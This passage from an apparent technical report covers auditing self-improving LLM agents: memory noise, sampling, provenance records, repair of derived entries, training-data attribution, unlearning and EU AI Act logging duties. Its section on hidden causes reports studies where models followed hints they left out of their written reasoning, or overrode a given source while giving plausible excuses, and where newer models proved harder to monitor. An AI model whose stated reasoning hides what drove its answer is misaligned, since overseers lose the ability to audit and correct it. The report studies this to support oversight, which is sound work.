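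In one of Zhang's experiments, a shopping agent scored 0.64 with lessons from 8 episodes but only 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. Without the no-memory score, a developer would have known that the lessons had got worse but not that they had become useless. Raw episodes can do better, which may be partly because agents rely on them more. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports that agents rely on raw episodes but often overlook or misread condensed lessons. Memory clearly helped in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), where agents with memory solved 47 to 49 of 50 new tasks and an agent without it solved 39.

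The control needs repeated measurement because an agent's scores can vary even when the agent hasn't changed. In *Trace Evolution Bench*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave an unchanged agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro the same 40 coding tasks four times in each of three separate runs. Its scores varied by 5 to 12.5 points within each run. They then tested methods that let the agent learn from its own traces. They counted a method's gain only if it exceeded the unchanged agent's gain by more than the range of the unchanged agent's scores.

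Seven of nine DeepSeek results passed, but no method passed in every run on all three models tested. The seven passes are weaker evidence than they appear because the unchanged DeepSeek agent happened to finish each run below its starting score, so a learning method could pass by gaining one or two tasks out of 40.

Noise does more harm when an agent uses its scores to decide whether to keep changes to itself. *PACE* (2026) describes agents that accepted any change that raised a noisy test score. They accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and a separate check found that 72% to 100% of these were not real improvements. When the agents used a statistical test to decide which changes to accept, they accepted fewer than one per run.

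The order of tasks also matters. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two memory methods on web-browsing tasks, running each experiment three times. With the tasks in their usual order, which begins with easy ones, the better method raised average success by 1.5 points, a gain that could be due to chance. When the team shuffled the tasks, the same method lowered average success by 4.5 points.

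Results also varied more between runs with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. One likely reason is that chance events early in a run affected what the agent did later. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated distances with a formula, which occasionally gave the right answer and so was saved to its memory. The earlier this happened, the more often the agent used the formula later.

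A developer can also test one entry at a time by having a model answer each question with and without it, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this method. For questions whose answers appeared on a stored web page, the raw page raised accuracy by 35 points, while a summary of the page raised it by only 4, even when the researchers filled the prompt to the same length. The model wrote the summaries without seeing the questions and often left out the answer.

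Scores in these tests can change even when the prompt doesn't. When Yang and colleagues repeated 1,124 identical requests without the memory a day later, 82 scores were different. The runs being compared should therefore take place in the same session. Testing entries one at a time also misses those that help or mislead only in combination.

### How many entries to check

A person can estimate how much of a memory is wrong by checking a random sample. If a fraction *c* of the entries is wrong, the probability that *n* checks find at least one wrong entry is

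1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

If 5% of the entries in a memory are wrong, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong entry. If only 1% are wrong, the same chance takes about 300 checks. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed is 3 divided by the share of wrong entries. If 60 checks find no errors, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that less than 5% of the memory is wrong.

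Checking a small sample of the memory can reveal errors, but it leaves most of them in place. If 500 of 10,000 entries are wrong, 60 random checks will find about three and miss about 497.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong entry. The database agent's own grader approved 76% of its wrong queries and rejected 10% of its right ones. If this grader reviewed a memory in which 5% of entries were wrong, it would have to check about 250 entries for a 95% chance of catching a wrong one, and it would also flag about 24 correct entries as wrong.

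Random checks are also poor at finding a rare faulty entry that the agent uses often. If one faulty join is the only wrong entry among 10,000, checking 60 random entries has a 0.6% chance of finding it. But if the agent retrieves that join in 5% of its tasks, checking everything it retrieved in 60 random tasks has about a 95% chance of finding it.

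## Tracing an error to its source and removing it

After finding a wrong answer, an auditor still has to establish where the error came from and what else it affected. If the database agent counts an order twice in March, the faulty join may come from an old query it retrieved, a lesson it read or a habit in its weights, or it may be a new mistake. These causes need different repairs, and the auditor can tell them apart only if the system kept the right records.

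### The records an audit needs

Three records cover most of the routes by which an error travels:

1. For each task, the entries that were in the model's context, in the version it read.
2. For each lesson, the episodes and earlier lessons that the model read when it wrote the lesson.
3. For each round of training, the traces in the training set, with the model version that wrote each one, any help it had in its prompt and the filter's verdict.

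An auditor can follow these records backwards from a wrong answer to its possible sources, or forwards from a bad entry to everything it may have influenced. The records take up little storage. An agent that reads four entries for each of 50,000 tasks logs 200,000 identifiers, which fit in a few megabytes.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the source, time, writer, evidence and confidence whenever an agent writes a memory. When the agent changes a memory, the system should also record the previous version and the reason for the change. Old versions matter because an agent may have rewritten a lesson many times. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that keeps each memory's full history. Instead of overwriting a memory, it adds a revision and moves a marker to the current one.

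Reconstructing a record's sources afterwards is much harder. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that when systems summarize their records, they often destroy the links an auditor would need. Some tools try to recover these links from the text. *LMLineage* (2026) presents one that estimates how much of each sentence in an agent's output came from each source. In one demonstration, an agent summarized a session into memory, and the tool traced several sentences of the summary to the agent's standing instructions, which didn't need to be saved. Unlike a log of what was in the context, these attributions are estimates.

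### An audit of lessons and their ancestors

Wang and colleagues used records like these to test whether bad lessons tend to descend from other bad lessons. For each stored lesson, they first compared the agent's success rate on test tasks where it retrieved the lesson with its success rate on those where it didn't. They flagged the lesson if the agent had retrieved it at least three times and the success rate was at least five percentage points lower with the lesson than without it. They left lessons with too few retrievals unclassified.

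They then recorded each lesson's parents. Each episode has a list of the stored lessons that were in the agent's context at the time, and keeps it even after someone deletes those lessons. When the model writes a new lesson from several episodes, the new lesson's parents are all the lessons on those episodes' lists. A parent therefore only has to have been in context when the agent did the work, even if the model didn't read it while writing the new lesson.

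Finally, they compared lessons that had at least one flagged parent with lessons that had none. Those with a flagged parent were themselves flagged more often in most of the six combinations of model and task. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama 4 Scout on household chores.

Wang and colleagues state that this shows an association, not a cause. One reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and all of its lessons are harmless. It retrieves lessons about hard tasks mostly when it faces hard tasks, so these lessons seem to lower its success rate and are flagged. Other lessons written from the same hard tasks are flagged for the same reason. The audit would show a large gap even though no error had passed from parent to child.

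The flags are also noisy. If an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and has retrieved a harmless lesson only three times, there is about a 35% chance that it succeeded at most once, which is enough to flag the lesson. The comparison group of lessons without flagged parents may include some whose parents nobody could classify. A lesson with many parents is also more likely to have a flagged one by chance. Many lessons share ancestors and test tasks, so they don't count as independent evidence. The paper doesn't report how many lessons were in each group, and according to the paper, nobody checked the totals against the underlying logs. The gap of 0.55 is a good enough reason to run an experiment, but it is weak evidence for any stronger conclusion.

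The audit also compares only scores. It doesn't check whether the child contains the parent's mistake, which is what error reproduction means. A reviewer could check that for the database agent by looking for the same join in the parent and the child.

### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a lesson leaves the episodes it shaped, such as the database agent's 20 faulty queries, and any lessons the model has since drawn from them. Wang and colleagues split the risk that follows into three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the episodes behind a new lesson include one with a flagged parent, α the chance that such a lesson is itself flagged, and η the chance that the system then stores it. Each time the model writes a lesson, the probability of storing a flagged one with flagged ancestry is

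*q* × α × η

With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, this is 18%. Deleting the original rule stops it from influencing new episodes, but *q* stays above zero as long as the model can draw on the old ones. A developer can reduce *q* by excluding the old episodes, or reduce η by reviewing new lessons before storing them.

Existing memory products mostly don't trace an error to the entries derived from it. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems by deleting or correcting a source, or by changing a tool used by stored procedures. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries remained in use, and more than 92% of the agents' later actions still relied on invalidated information.

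Their own system handles a correction in four steps:

1. Withdraw the bad source and every entry derived from it, directly or through other entries.
2. Rebuild the derived entries from material that is still valid.
3. Test each rebuilt entry.
4. Return an entry to use only if it passes and everything it depends on has also been repaired.

This procedure leaves no affected entry in use, but that result follows from the design and assumes complete records of which entries were derived from which. The procedure also causes the system to lose stored entries. After deletions in one set of tool-using tasks, the system restored only 22.4% of the derived entries that it had not removed outright, and in a second set of tasks it restored 5.1%. The rates were higher after corrections, at 45.1% and 33.1%, because a corrected source gives the system something to rebuild from.

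Withdrawing every descendant can also remove far too much. Suppose an agent read four randomly chosen past entries for each task and stored the result. An entry present when the memory held 1,000 entries would, on average, be an ancestor of about 30% of the memory by the time it held 10,000. Real agents retrieve similar cases, which confines the spread to related tasks, but many descendants will still be unaffected by the error. For example, a query about office rents can be correct even if a faulty join was in the context when the agent wrote it. Ancestry identifies the entries that the error may have affected, and the auditor needs a further test to rule out those it didn't.

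### Replaying tasks with an entry removed

The stronger test is to run a task again with one entry missing. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, defines the effect of an event *e* in a run τ as

Δ*U*(*e*) = *U*(τ) − *U*(τ without *e*)

where *U* scores the outcome and the agent redoes everything after the removed event. A negative value means that the event did harm. *MemCredit* (2026) describes a careful version for web agents. Both runs start from the same saved state of the website and have the same other memories in the same order, so only the tested entry differs. Even then, part of the effect may come from the prompt being shorter.

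This test can miss an error that is stored in more than one entry. *MemCredit* notes that if two memories contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing. The database agent's faulty rule and its 20 faulty queries all recommend the same join, so an auditor who removed them one at a time could conclude that all 21 were harmless. The records of ancestry show which entries to remove together.

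The main difficulty is the number of runs required. Suppose an entry lowers an agent's success rate from 50% to 45%. An auditor needs about 1,600 runs with the entry and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level. Testing 10,000 entries that way would take 32 million runs. Detecting a drop from 60% to 30% takes only about 40 runs of each kind. Matched runs from a shared starting point can reduce these numbers, but it still makes sense to test only suspect entries, by replaying tasks where the agent used them. To check one method of scoring memories, *HiMPO* (2026) started from 2,000 recorded runs and compared the scores with the effects of 750 interventions, such as undoing a single memory update and letting the agent continue.

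Ordinary logs already record which entries the agent retrieved and whether it succeeded, but this is often not enough to tell whether an entry helps or hurts. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves this for agents that retrieve the same number of entries for every task, as most do. Their logs may show that one entry is worse than another, but not that it is worse than no entry. Suppose an agent always retrieves four entries and succeeds 60% of the time. It might succeed just as often with no memory, or it might succeed only 40% of the time without memory and gain five percentage points from each entry. Both possibilities would produce the same log, however long the log became.

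Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 standard memory tests and found none in which the log could be used to determine the value of any memory. The remedy is to vary how many entries the agent retrieves and to include relevant ones it has seldom used. On one collection of questions, this raised the share of memories with a measurable value from 0.1% to 79.7% but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. On another, accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Developers who expect to need an audit should therefore vary retrieval from the start.

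Replaying single tasks measures how an entry affects the agent when the agent reads it. To test whether the database agent's error reproduces itself, an auditor would have to run the original 20 tasks once with the faulty rule and once without it, have the model write new lessons from each set of records, and count how often the faulty join appears in those lessons. Wang and colleagues didn't run this kind of experiment.

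### Finding the training examples behind a behaviour

Every trace in the training set contributes to the same weights, so no log can show which one a model "used" for an answer. Training-data attribution tries to estimate each example's contribution, meaning how the model's behaviour would have changed if developers had trained it without that example. Measuring this exactly requires a new training run for every example, which *Under the Influence* (2026) calls infeasible for large language models.

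The best-known shortcut is the influence function. For a training example *z* and a test example *z*′, it estimates that removing *z* from *n* examples changes the loss (a measure of error) on *z*′ by about

(1/*n*) ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L* is the direction to move the weights to increase the loss on an example, and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. If the two gradients point the same way, training on *z* helped with *z*′, so removing *z* would raise the loss on *z*′. The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of a smooth loss function. Developers rarely train neural networks that far, and the loss is often flat in some directions, in which case *H* has no inverse.

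The estimates are correspondingly unreliable. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *Under the Influence* adds that the true effect of removing one example is hard to measure because it varies with the random choices made in each training run. In *LoRIF* (2026), averaging out that randomness to check the estimates for 50 examples took 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards.

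Researchers therefore often use checks that take less compute. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes retraining on random subsets of the data to see whether the attribution estimates predict the results. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a proxy that measures how a set of suspected examples affects the probability of a given output, and compares the proxy with full retraining. Attribution methods can produce a shortlist of traces worth reading. They are weakest when many examples each contribute a little, as in subliminal learning, where a bias is spread thinly over thousands of traces, because scores for single examples tend to miss the effects of the group.

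In an ordinary training set, removing one example leaves the others unchanged, but when a model writes its own training data, removing a trace from the first round changes the model that writes the second. Most of these methods don't account for this. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two effects of removing a trace that auditors can easily confuse. The first is how the final model would change if all later data stayed the same. The second is how it would change if the altered model generated its later data afresh. Rege proves that the first effect doesn't in general determine the second, and constructs an example in which they have opposite signs.

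Such a reversal could happen if a model learned a useful method from a clumsy trace and then applied it well in later rounds. With the later data held fixed, removing the clumsy trace looks like an improvement, because the data still includes good traces that the model would never have produced without it.

### Removing an error from the weights

Unlearning is further training that aims to suppress what a model learned from particular examples while preserving everything else. Zhao and colleagues' repair system includes seven unlearning methods for skills stored in weights. Their records of ancestry supply the examples to forget and the examples to keep. A repaired skill has to pass tests of how well it suppresses the examples to forget and how much ability it retains on the examples to keep.

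A model that passes such tests no longer displays the behaviour on the test prompts, but its weights may still carry it, and a little further training can revive material the model seemed to have forgotten. This is a particular weakness in self-training, because the model will be trained again, possibly on traces that contain the same mistake. Unlearning is better suited to limiting the damage while a developer prepares a proper repair than to replacing that repair.

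The dependable way to remove an error is to delete the bad traces and retrain from a model that wasn't trained on them. STaR makes this fairly simple because it restarts from the original weights every round. But if a bad trace entered the training data in round three, the model trained on it generated the traces for round four, so the developer has to redo every round from the third onward. Removal is harder in systems that keep updating one model, because the developer needs a copy saved before the error entered. At one update every five hours, Composer would go through about 34 updates in a week, so fixing an error found a week late would require a copy saved before all of them.

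### When the written trace hides the cause

Reading a trace may not reveal the source of an error, because the trace may not mention what determined the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models followed a hint in the prompt but left it out of their written reasoning. Other models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, so a trace is better evidence about a hard calculation than about a simple judgment.

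A trace can also contain a plausible reason for doing the wrong task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stick to a given source when they are inclined to reject it. Claude Sonnet reasoned its way to overriding the source in 65.1% of its traces, for example by calling it misinformation. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without showing this in its reasoning, while 81.3% of DeepSeek-V3's traces were faithful. These are older models, and the percentages apply to material chosen to provoke a conflict.

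Developers report that their newest models are harder to monitor in this way. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding of "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, although the model's reasoning remains legible. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

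This affects learning as well as auditing, because a model that writes lessons from old traces has only the stated reasons to work from. If the database agent copied a join from a stored query but justified it with a remark about delivery dates, the lesson may be about delivery dates. An auditor should therefore rely on the program's log of what was in the context, and treat the agent's explanation as a hypothesis to test by replay.

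### What European law will require

Two provisions of the European Union's AI Act are relevant to these records, but both apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants, but generally not an agent that reports sales figures. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on sale. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. An amendment postponed the original deadlines, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

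Under Article 15(4), as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops. Article 15(4) has the same application dates as the other high-risk requirements.

Neither Article 12 nor Article 15 mentions lessons, ancestry or training traces. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, such as the times of use and the data that led to a match. Article 15(4) refers to "possibly biased outputs", which clearly covers the grant agent's drift toward approval but may not cover a faulty join that causes errors without bias. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings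 in Article 15 more generally. Technical standards could add the missing detail, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

An auditor could still reasonably argue for much of what this kind of audit needs. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original assessment didn't foresee. An auditor could therefore ask which learned changes the developer foresaw and how the log would reveal any others. Those questions are difficult to answer without dated versions of the memory and the weights. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, already treats Article 12 as a reason to give every dataset and training run an identifier, so that someone can trace unwanted behaviour back to the training data. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*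 (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient where people and AI systems share the work, because many failures arise in how they delegate to and supervise each other.

Under Article 15(4), an auditor could ask for a list of every way outputs return as inputs, a comparison with a frozen control, and proof that correcting an entry also corrects the entries derived from it. These requests rest on interpretations of the article that no court or standard has yet confirmed.

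Public disclosures don't show which traces entered a training round or which episodes produced a lesson. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about monitoring their models' reasoning. They looked for five indicators, including whether outsiders can see the raw reasoning and how faithful it is. No company reported all five, and none of the indicators covers the source of training traces or lessons. Customers can obtain part of this record from some products. For example, Anthropic's Dreams keeps the old memory store alongside the new one, but an outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation to see either store.
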